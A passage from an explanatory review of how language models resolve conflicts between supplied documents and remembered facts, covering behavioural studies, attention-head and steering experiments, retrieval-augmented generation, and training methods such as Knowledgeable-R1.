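The study used 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by how many people read the relevant Wikipedia page. Each question had a one-sentence "document" that gave a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. Five models answered the questions without the document, with it, and in two versions that included their earlier answer. In one version, a single message quoted that answer back to the model. In the other, the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply, followed by a message saying that a new source disagreed. A further test compared two instructions on 100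 of the questions, for a total of 9,970 calls across the study.

The table shows the percentage of document answers.

| Model | Sentence alone | Earlier answer quoted | Earlier answer in conversation | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
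| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Quoting GPT-5.5's earlier answer made no difference, but placing it in the conversation as the model's own reply lowered the share of answers that followed the document by about 14 points. Gemini followed the false sentence almost every time in both versions. DeepSeek had the largest drop, but a quarter of its replies in the conversation version matched neither the document's answer nor the one from memory, so only about 21% gave the answer from memory.

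Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model's commitment to its first answer. But only the two-message version included the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models less likely to rely on the sentence. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing the earlier answer and the warning each without the other. Until someone does, a student who has just asked a chatbot for the true speed of light would be wise to start a new conversation before asking about the handout.

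### The popularity slope

Once the models had answered, they followed a false sentence less often when it concerned a well-known subject. Claude followed it 95% of the time for the least-read subjects and 72% for the most-read. GPT-5.5 went from 95% to 71%, Llama from 85% to 54%, and DeepSeek from 64% to 43%. Gemini's rate fell by less than two points. When the models saw the false sentence without having answered first, only Llama's rate varied clearly with how widely read the subject was.

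Jeripity Venkata also fitted a curve to all the questions at once. Each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a model answered from the document fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. This means that if Claude follows the false sentence 90% of the time for one subject, it should still follow it about 79% of the time for a subject with ten times as many page views.

The slope may arise partly because the models didn't know the obscure facts. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of their earlier answers were wrong. When the prompt quoted Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time if that answer was wrong and 57% if it was right. The other models showed much smaller differences. Comparing popular and obscure facts that a model knows equally well would give a cleaner result.

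The study has other limits. One researcher did the work, using one dataset mostly about films, books and other creative works. The scoring looked for matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss short surnames. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Leaving out the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence weakened Llama's slope but didn't remove it.

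### What the task asks for

The instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, every reply that matched either the document or the model's memory gave the document's answer. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the share of those replies that gave the document's answer fell to between 6% and 71%.

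These percentages leave out replies that matched neither source. Out of each model's 100 replies, the breakdown by popularity implies 5 document answers each for Claude and GPT-5.5, 6 for Gemini, 41 for Llama and 63 for DeepSeek. The commercial models clearly could ignore the false sentence, while the two open models often kept using it after the prompt told them not to.

The student's question about what the handout prints is closest to the document-only instruction, so a perfect result there is reassuring. But Sun and colleagues, whose *Task Matters* appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, found that a conflict lowers accuracy even when the task needs only the document. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on five tasks:

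- copying the sentence that answers the question
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from memory alone
- giving both the passage's answer and the remembered one
- answering from two conflicting passages, with no instruction about which source to prefer

For each question, the researchers first established the model's answer from memory by asking in several wordings. They then prepared three passages: one that agreed with that answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. If a model answers that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

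Conflict between the passage and the models' memory barely affected copying. But when the models had to answer questions from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with the implausible passage than with the agreeing one. Memory may also have raised its score with the agreeing passage, so the gap doesn't mean that 31% of its replies came from memory.

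The two studies' results may differ because their tasks do. Jeripity Venkata's sentences state the answer in almost the same words as the question, so the model can nearly copy it. The passages in *Task Matters* often required some paraphrase or inference, and the models had to write an explanation before choosing one of four options. That extra work may give memory more chances to affect the answer, as a calculation with the handout's speed of light does.

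When the task called for memory alone, GPT-5.2 followed the document too much, rather than too little as in the other task. It answered 89.2% of questions correctly with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

Adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief improved performance on tasks that depended on the passage and reduced it on tasks that depended on memory. Repeating the original passage to match the length of the passage with its explanation worked about as well on passage tasks and did less harm on memory tasks. These results come from questions with more than one acceptable answer and passages that GPT-4o helped to edit, so they may not hold for a fact as settled as a physical constant.

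### Plausibility in newer models

More recent models still respond differently to believable and absurd passages. In November 2026, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* reported a multiple-choice test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. The test included data from Xie and colleagues and new passages about psychology, economics and health. On both sets of passages, the models chose the document's false answer most of the time. They chose it least often on FaithEval, a dataset whose passages openly contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory more often than the others.

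A formal style didn't make false claims more persuasive. The researchers rewrote each claim as a social-media post, an encyclopaedia-style article and an academic paper, then asked the models to use the text in a writing task. Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to do the task as the text became more formal, possibly because the longer versions contained more false details to notice. The other models mostly did the task with every version.

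### The conditions compared

The table leaves out document length and the number of agreeing passages, which an earlier section covers. "More" and "fewer" refer to document answers.

| Condition | Effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent passage replaces a name-swapped one | More | Good for models from 2023, which saw both kinds; coherence and added detail changed together |
| Fine-tuning has taught the model the answer | Fewer | Good for T5; says little about chatbots |
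| The text also contains the remembered answer | Fewer | Good for models from 2023 and 2024; a small effect in unedited passages |
| The passage supporting memory comes first or last | Depends on the model | Good evidence against a general rule; four models from 2023 |
| The model has already given its own answer | Fewer in four of five models | Moderate; one study, whose prompt also announced a disagreement |
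| The fact is well known | Fewer once the model has answered | Moderate; clear in four of five models, but they knew the famous facts better |
| The claim is absurd | Usually fewer | Moderate; several studies, with little effect on copying |
| The prompt asks only for the document's answer | More | Strong for copying a stated answer; weaker when the model has to interpret the text |
| The prompt asks for the model's own knowledge | Fewer | Strong for the direction; the size varies greatly between models |

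## What happens inside the network when memory and document disagree?

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and both the document and the model's weights raise or lower those scores. It doesn't find a separate answer in each and then compare them. Researchers can measure which parts of the network contribute to a score. By changing some of those parts, they have made small open models switch from answering mostly from memory to answering mostly from the document, and the reverse. Most of these experiments used a single false sentence about a capital city.

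### How a transformer scores the next token

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, or vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to each vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens through many separate units called heads. Each head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and copies information from each token in proportion to its share. Suppose the prompt says "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. A head that gives most of its attention to "London" can add information about London to the last token's vector.

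Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so they can't retrieve anything from elsewhere in the document. When a token's vector matches a pattern stored in the layer's weights, the layer adds the associated information to that vector. This can add information about Warsaw to the vector for "Poland", even if the prompt never mentions Warsaw.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for each candidate, called a logit. Because the vector is a sum, the logit is one too, apart from a rescaling step:

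logit of "London" = contributions of all heads + contributions of all feed-forward layers + contribution of the starting vector

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "London" is 2 higher than that of "Warsaw", the model is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to produce "London" as "Warsaw".

This might suggest that attention supplies the document answer and feed-forward layers supply the memory answer. There is good evidence that attention matters for the document answer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared attention models with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at individual tokens. When given 31-line texts containing a planted falsehood, nine attention models repeated the falsehood 91% of the time on average, compared with 53% for five state-space models. The gap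 was also large in four pairs of models trained on the same data.

But attention carries remembered facts as well. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed this with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and blocked attention from the last token to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" made that answer more likely, but blocking "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. Early feed-forward layers apparently add facts about France to the model's representation of the word "France", and later attention heads copy "Paris" from there.

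The false sentence therefore helps to produce both answers. The same may be true of the student's handout. The line containing 2.3 × 10^8 also contains the words "speed of light", which could lead the model to recall 299,792,458.

When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence, it answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time. In these cases it mostly copied "Paris" from the text instead of recalling it from "France". The same answer can therefore come from either the text or the model's memory.

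### Heads that favour memory or the document

Changing a single attention head reversed most answers in one small model, Pythia-1.4B. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave nearly 63,000 false prompts. They then calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads (16 in each of 24 layers) added to the logit of the true capital compared with the false one.

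An attention head in layer 15 was labelled a memory head because it consistently favoured the true capital. Multiplying part of its output by −0.7 raised document answers from 26% to 86% and reduced memory answers from 43% to 4%. The change also removed the model's tendency to give more memory answers about countries that appear often in its training data.

Multiplying by −0.7 makes the head suppress the true capital rather than just switching the head off. The result therefore shows that one head can overturn the answer, but not that this head normally supplies most of the memory answer. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues also found a context head, which favoured the document, but strengthening it added only 12 percentage points to the share of document answers.

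The memory head seems to have been specific to geography, since the words it promoted most were largely place names and related terms. When the researchers made the same change on a dataset of more varied facts, such as which company developed a product, both memory answers and document answers became less common, and more replies matched neither.

Jin and colleagues removed groups of heads instead of rescaling one. To measure a head's importance, they ran a prompt normally and again with the false capital blanked out. They then inserted the head's output from the second run into the first and checked how the answer's score changed. Across eight models with up to 13 billion weights, removing heads that favoured the document raised the share of answers from memory from 50% to 94%, while removing heads that favoured memory raised the share from the document from 50% to 89%.

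The researchers chose the heads using questions about capitals, but removing them also changed answers about official languages, countries and continents. In Llama 2 7B, the share of answers about official languages that came from the document rose from 80% to almost 100%. These topics are all geography, though, and on general questions with five retrieved passages, the improvement averaged only about 6%. The researchers didn't check whether removing the heads harmed the models' other abilities.

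### Retrieval heads

To answer from a long document, a model first has to carry the relevant information to the end of the prompt, and a small share of attention heads carries most of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads with tests that hide a short passage, the "needle", in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave that token more attention than any other and the model then generated the same token. A head's score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 scores 0.9. In about 600 tests per model, with texts of up to 50,000 tokens, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

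When the researchers switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only a few of the strongest heads were switched off, weaker retrieval heads could partly replace them, so a model's answer might include the sandwich from the San Francisco needle but leave out Dolores Park.

With all the retrieval heads switched off, a model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of giving the document's answer, as GPT-4 Turbo had in Machlab's test with the same sentence. Something similar probably happens inside the network when a model falls back on memory: the document contributes little to the scores, but the model still produces a fluent, plausible answer. When unmodified models made something up, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the prompt, which often receives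 attention although it carries little information.

Retrieval heads also matter for reasoning. In Mistral 7B, switching them off clearly reduced scores when the model worked through a problem step by step. It made little difference when the model answered immediately, presumably because those answers came mainly from memory. This may partly explain why models are worse at calculating with a changed constant than at repeating it, since they probably have to retrieve the printed value again partway through.

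As in other needle tests, nothing in the models' memory competed with these needles. A model with working retrieval heads could still answer 299,792,458 if the rest of the network favoured that number strongly enough.

### ReDeEP: reading the right passage and losing it

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that models lose information after reading it. The paper examines replies by Llama 2 7B Chat to questions and writing tasks with supplied documents. Human annotators had already marked which replies contained hallucinations, meaning claims that the document contradicted or didn't support.

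The researchers scored each reply in two ways. The context score measures how similar the output is to the parts of the document that the model's attention heads attended to most. The memory score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher in faithful replies. In the later feed-forward layers, the memory score was higher in replies with hallucinations.

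To test whether these parts of the network cause errors, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise. Separately, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made faithful replies less likely, and they did more harm than the same changes to nearby heads and layers. But a tenfold increase is far outside a model's normal range, so while the result shows that the layers matter, it doesn't show that slightly too much output from them causes ordinary errors.

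The result most relevant to override indicates that the model made most of its mistakes after locating the right passage. The researchers split each document into short spans and asked GPT-4o whether the span that received the most attention from the heads was relevant to the error. GPT-4o judged it relevant in 77.5% of cases.

The annotations don't separate remembered facts from misreadings and invented details, so the errors they mark aren't necessarily overrides. The memory score is also ambiguous, because a feed-forward layer can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to stored facts, such as grammar. Sun and colleagues built a hallucination detector from the two kinds of score. On this model's replies, it reached an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the best of the other methods they tried. The scores contain some information about errors but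 leave much unexplained.

### Heads that do both jobs

An attention head that pushes the model towards memory with one prompt can push it towards the document with another. Li, Chen and Tong (*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ICML 2025) tested this with single false sentences and with coherent paragraphs that argued for the false answer. In Gemma 2B, they selected the four heads whose removal most increased document answers when the prompt contained a false sentence. The table shows how removing each head changed the probability of the document answer, in percentage points.

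| Head removed | With a false sentence | With a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | up 18 points | up 4 points |
| Layer 15, head 6 | up 16 points | up 8 points |
| Layer 9, head 3 | up 13 points | down 17 points |
| Layer 13, head 5 | up 11 points | down 13 points |

When the supplied text is a single sentence, all four heads look like memory heads, and removing any of them made the memory answer slightly less likely. When it is a paragraph, removing either of the last two made the document answer less likely and the memory answer more likely, so those two had been supporting the document answer. Fouilhé and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that changing a single head may not reliably control a model.

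The effect of removing several heads also isn't the sum of their separate effects. Li and colleagues ranked heads that each made the true answer more likely when removed alone. With a false paragraph in the prompt and no heads removed, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the top head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. This is probably because removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

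A small theoretical model shows how one head could learn both jobs. It has two layers with one head each, and it learns two tasks. One is to recall a stored fact about a subject, and the other is to repeat the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a cue. The head in the second layer learns to do both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the copied word wins if

e^C₁ × C₃ > e^C₂ × C₄

C₁ and C₂ are the head's attention scores for the word it could copy and for the subject. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored fact. If the two sides are nearly equal, a small change in attention is enough to change the answer. This model has no separate step for assessing which source is more reliable.

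Li and colleagues also developed JuICE, a control method that runs each prompt twice. It records the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second. When the prompts contained false paragraphs, JuICE raised Gemma 2B's share of true answers from 0.2% to 73%. The head removal that Jin and colleagues used raised it to 42%.

JuICE can also make models follow the document more often. On the name-swapped passages of Longpre and colleagues, it raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that matched the document from 24.5% to 49.5%. Removing attention heads reached 48.2%, but needed 200 examples to choose the heads, compared with 4 for JuICE.

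### A direction that selects the source

Models that follow instructions seem to represent which source they should use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct false passages with an instruction either to use only the passage or to ignore it. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer when told to use the passage and the answer from memory when told to ignore it. After fine-tuning on this task, the model reached 95% accuracy.

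The researchers then copied attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, although the document answer didn't become likely until after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it produces the answer.

In the vector at layer 16, Minder and colleagues found a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers, that carries this choice. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the vector's value along that direction themselves:

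new vector = old vector without its part along the direction + c × direction

With c = 6 the model tended to answer from the passage, and with c = −6 from memory. It got 83% of the questions right at both settings. The same direction gave 73% on the standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not fine-tuned for the task. On the base model, which has no training in following instructions, it gave 0% unless the prompt included worked examples. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

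This is compatible with heads that do both jobs, because a head's behaviour depends on its input, and the value along this direction is part of the input to later heads. It is unclear whether the same direction is responsible when a model answers from memory without being told to, since the researchers found it using explicit instructions.

Steering also worked better when the models could copy the answer directly. If a passage said that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question asked for (5 + 1) / 2, the models were less reliable than when the passage gave the final result.

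A conflict can also show up in a network's internal activity without appearing in its answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compared internal activity for pairs of texts, one with a conflict and one without. In the middle and late layers, the activity distinguished the two with an AUC above 0.85 for most kinds of conflict.

### Attention dilution: a toy calculation

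Length could favour memory because a head's attention shares always add up to 100%, so every added token takes a little attention from the rest. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that a head gives the needle a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. In a prompt of N tokens, the needle's share is

share = e^10 / (e^10 + N − 1)

Suppose also that the document adds 8 times this share to the logit of its answer, and that memory always adds 3 to the logit of the other answer. The last column counts only these two answers.

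| Tokens in the prompt | Needle's share of attention | Document's contribution | Memory's contribution | Chance of the document answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 7.7 | 3 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 5.5 | 3 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 1.4 | 3 | 17% |

The two answers are equally likely at about 36,700 tokens, where the needle's share is 3/8. Even at 100,000 tokens, the needle receives far more attention than any other single token. A researcher who checked only where the head attended most would conclude that the model had found the passage and call the memory answer an override. But the same model would give the document answer if the prompt were shorter, which is typical of a fallback. Override and fallback may be just as hard to tell apart in a real network.

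Real models may not behave like this, because they can learn to score the needle higher. Raising its score from 10 to 14.6 would restore the 96% share at 100,000 tokens. Extra text could also dilute memory's contribution if attention heads fetch 299,792,458 from the words "speed of light".

The other tokens also differ in score. In the toy model, one rival token with the needle's score takes as much attention as 22,026 ordinary ones. This fits Liu's finding that rival statements do far more harm than neutral padding. Across about 126,000 trials on five small models, the share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text hurt performance, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%.

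Two of Liu's results contradict the toy model's assumptions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the harm stayed near zero until the attention share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply, whereas the document in the toy model loses influence steadily. (The similarity to 3/8 is a coincidence.) Liu also hid the neutral padding from attention while leaving the needle at its original distance. Under the toy model, this should have helped, but accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points, perhaps because models never encounter such gaps in training. Liu didn't change the attention on the needle directly, so the link between attention and errors is a correlation.

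### What position encoding adds

The toy model also ignores distance, but the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Many open models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors a head compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. Some of the numbers in these vectors rotate quickly and help the head tell nearby positions apart, while others rotate slowly and remain informative over long distances.

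*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested which of these numbers retrieval heads depend on. The models had to retrieve random five-character passphrases placed in extracts from old books. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0%, while switching off 87 random heads made no difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy only to 58%.

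Bayram then left the heads on and set some of each head's 128 numbers to zero. In OLMo-2, zeroing the 32 slowest numbers in each of 30 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 18% at 4,096 tokens, while zeroing 32 random ones left it at 98%. Zeroing only the 16 slowest reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to about 28% at 4,096 tokens and 22% at 8,192, though the comparison comes from a single run. In OLMo-2, zeroing the 16 slowest hardly affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

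These results identify one way long-distance retrieval can fail while the model still writes fluently. They also make it more plausible that STRING, which replaces rare distances with common ones, works by helping retrieval heads. But because the study used random needles, it can't show whether such a failure leads the model to answer from memory.

### From short prompts to long documents

The studies of conflicting facts and the studies of long texts hardly overlap. Yu, Jin, Li, Minder and their colleagues tested conflicting facts, but mostly in prompts of a sentence or a paragraph. Wu and colleagues and Bayram used long texts, but with needles the models couldn't already know. Sun and colleagues used realistic documents but didn't establish which errors came from memory. None of them traced how a model handles a well-known fact when a long document contradicts it.

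The general picture probably applies to larger models. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every model they examined, from one with 6 billion weights to Mixtral 8x7B, with about 47 billion, and models that can quote from long documents need some way to copy from them. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. A larger model has many more heads that can replace one another, so changing a single head should matter less. The list of retrieval heads also depends on the method used to identify them, and two methods that Bayram applied to Qwen2.5-7B produced lists that shared only 22% of their heads.

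These experiments don't cover reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the context. If the model writes 299,792,458 once, its heads can copy the number from there, much as GPT-2 XL copied "Paris" when the prompt contained it. A check of where the heads attended would then show copying from the context, although the number originally came from memory.

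An experimenter could test directly whether the long prompt weakens the copying, using an open model that accepts long prompts. They would run the model on the altered page alone, then on the full handout with the retrieval heads' outputs from the first run inserted. If the inserted outputs changed the answer from 299,792,458 to 2.3 × 10^8, the long prompt had weakened the copying. If they didn't, the cause would probably lie elsewhere in the network. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude, GPT or Gemini models because the developers don't release the weights, so they have to rely on behavioural tests such as the paired handouts.

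## When should the document win?

When a document contradicts what a model remembers, answering from memory is wrong if the user asks what the document says, but it can be better if the user asks what is true. The right reply to a question about an altered number therefore depends on which of these the user is asking.

Suppose a paracetamol leaflet misprints the maximum daily dose for adults as 8 grams. The usual limit is 4 grams, and 8 can cause serious liver damage. A proofreader checking the leaflet against the approved text asks a model what limit the leaflet gives. The model should answer 8 grams. If it answers 4, the proofreader will see a match and pass the leaflet, and the misprint will reach patients. But if a patient attaches the same leaflet and asks how much paracetamol is safe to take, the model should answer 4 grams.

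If the reply also gave the other number, the proofreader would learn that the 8 is probably a misprint, and the patient would learn why the reply differs from the leaflet. Giving both numbers also helps when the question is ambiguous. Someone who attaches a leaflet and asks "What's the maximum dose?" could be asking about the leaflet or the drug.

The extra sentence isn't always welcome. A program that processes thousands of leaflets may accept only a number, so its developer could add a separate field for warnings. A teacher who has explained that the handout's speed of light is deliberately wrong doesn't need a reminder with every answer.

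### The case for the document

For much of what people upload, the model has no relevant memory. Training gives it only an idea of what is typical, but a tenancy agreement may require 90 days' notice when most require 30, and a doctor may have prescribed less than the standard dose because the patient has kidney disease. If Napoleon wins at Waterloo in a novel, the real outcome doesn't help answer a question about the plot. And if the world has changed since training, the document may be the only source with the right answer.

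An answer from the document is also easier to check than one from the model's memory, which comes without a page to look up. A reader can find the number in the document and, if it is wrong, have it corrected for everyone.

The user also has the right to decide what the task is. A human translator who finds 8 grams in a leaflet should normally keep it in the translation and raise the problem with the client. A model that changes it to 4 without saying so has done a different job from the one the user asked for.

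### The case against

These arguments are strongest when the user chose the document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step chooses the passages, and the user may never see them. The search may return a page about a drug with a similar name, an old page with a limit that regulators have since lowered, or a page that someone planted to mislead.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) shows that false passages can make a model less accurate than no passages. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 32% of a set of single-step questions without passages, 74% with true passages and 11% with false ones. Irrelevant passages did much less damage, lowering its score on questions from the Chinese pharmacists' licensing exam from 64% to 62%.

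Even so, this model would usually do better with the passages than without them. If a share r of them is true, its expected score on the single-step questions is

74r + 11(1 − r)

This exceeds 32 once r is above a third, so the passages would help even if more than half of them were false. The threshold is this low because the model can answer so few questions from memory. A current model can answer far more, so the passages would presumably have to be much more reliable to improve its answers.

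### Telling a change from an error

A surprising passage is more likely to be right when it concerns a fact that can change. The baseball player Juan Soto joined the New York Mets after many models' training had ended, so a passage that gives him a new team may be correct. A passage that says he was born anywhere other than Santo Domingo is wrong.

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether open models use this clue in *When Facts Change*. They collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number of stable ones, such as birthplaces. For each fact, they used a language model to write one true and one false passage of three or four sentences. They then prompted the tested models to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to answer from it or from memory.

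The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a passage and with one.

| Model | Stable fact, false passage | Changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 35 → 14 | 4 → 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34 → 5 | 6 → 83 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38 → 8 | 5 → 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 → 11 | 8 → 81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57 → 34 | 12 → 64 |

The right-hand column is strong evidence for following recent documents, since memory was almost useless for the changed facts. But most of the smaller models accepted passages so readily that they also lost the bulk of their correct answers about stable facts. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, kept more of its correct answers but accepted fewer of the true updates.

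The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Wallat and colleagues used another model to classify 1,000 reasoning traces per condition. When a false passage contradicted a stable fact, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentioned a conflict only 17% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it could answer half of them from memory. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned one 42% of the time. In 79% of cases it discussed whether the fact could change, but it used that to accept or reject the passage in only 3.5%. When the fact had changed and the passage was true, it used that to judge the passage in 63% of cases.

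Asking the models to think about whether the answer could change helped some of them accept true updates. GPT-OSS-20B's score on the changed facts rose from 52% to 72%. This instruction didn't help the models reject false passages about stable facts, where GPT-OSS-120B still gave the false answer about 58% of the time.

Even a model that used the clue perfectly would make mistakes. A false report that Soto had joined the Chicago White Sox is as plausible as the true report that he had joined the Mets, so the model would need to know where the passage came from. Drug limits occasionally change, so an unfamiliar limit on a regulator's current page may be a revision, while a doubled limit on a leaflet of unknown origin is more likely to be an error.

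### Knowledgeable-R1

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* proposes Knowledgeable-R1, a method that trains a model to resist wrong passages. The model generates several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer scores well if it matches the true answer, regardless of what the passage contains.

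GRPO, a standard form of this training, generated answers only with the passage in the prompt. A model that nearly always follows the passage rarely answers from memory under those conditions, so training has few such answers to reinforce. Knowledgeable-R1 gets around this in three steps:

1. The model answers without the passage, and training reinforces the correct answers.
2. The model answers with the passage, and training again reinforces the correct answers.
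3. The procedure takes the answers from step 1, puts the passage back in the prompt, and makes the model more or less likely to give those answers there.

To decide how strongly to reinforce an answer in step 3, the procedure compares its reward R with the rewards of all the answers from steps 2 and 3:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a false passage leads to four wrong answers in step 2, while two of the four remembered answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right remembered answer gets a score of 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. The procedure then multiplies the negative scores of remembered answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. On the conflict questions, this factor settled at 0.01 within eight steps, so training strongly encouraged right remembered answers and hardly discouraged wrong ones. Answers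 based on the passage also get a second score based on how they compare with each other, which favours the passage when both sources are right.

The researchers tested passages that were true, false, self-contradictory, irrelevant or only partly relevant. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for the true and false passages, in the order plain prompting, GRPO, Knowledgeable-R1.

| Model and questions | True passages | False passages |
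|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-step | 74 / 80 / 81 | 11 / 26 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step | 66 / 78 / 75 | 13 / 27 / 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several conflicts | 66 / 77 / 76 | 8 / 20 / 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-step | 76 / 83 / 80 | 25 / 39 / 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multi-step | 65 / 78 / 74 | 23 / 42 / 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several conflicts | 62 / 80 / 80 | 16 / 36 / 41 |

Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO on every set with false passages. With true passages, it always beat plain prompting but trailed GRPO on four of the six sets, by two to four points. Which of the two methods is better overall therefore depends on how often the passages are wrong. Knowledgeable-R1 comes out ahead when more than about 13% of passages are false for Qwen on multi-step questions, and when more than about 33% are false for Llama on single-step questions.

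Knowledgeable-R1's headline gain of 22.89 percentage points over GRPO is for Qwen with false passages, counting only questions the model could answer without a passage. Across all questions with false passages, Qwen's average gain was about 13 points. Differences on the other kinds of passage were mostly smaller. With self-contradictory passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored one point higher than GRPO on Qwen and three points lower on Llama.

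Some of the improvement over plain prompting probably has little to do with resisting false passages. After training, Qwen answered 44% of the multi-step questions correctly with false passages in the prompt, while the untrained model answered only 26% correctly with no passages. Qwen may also have learned to reason better, or to give answers in the form the scoring required. The false passages in training and testing came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned to recognise their style. It still beat GRPO on false passages when 99% of the training passages were true, so it didn't need many false ones.

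This reward is wrong for the proofreader because it would count "8 grams" as a mistake. The experiments score only whether answers are true, so they can't show whether the training makes a model worse at reporting what a text contains. STRING, the change to position encoding, made the opposite tradeoff, improving reading but weakening useful recall.

### Fabricated medical trials

Models can also report a text accurately when they ought to object to it. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials, and supplied the relevant trial reports, about two per question. They replaced the treatment in the questions and reports with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or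 heroin. Nine models then judged whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, and could also answer "uncertain".

The models were more often uncertain about the substitutes without the trial reports than with them. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and none refused. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Neither model size nor medical training made much difference.

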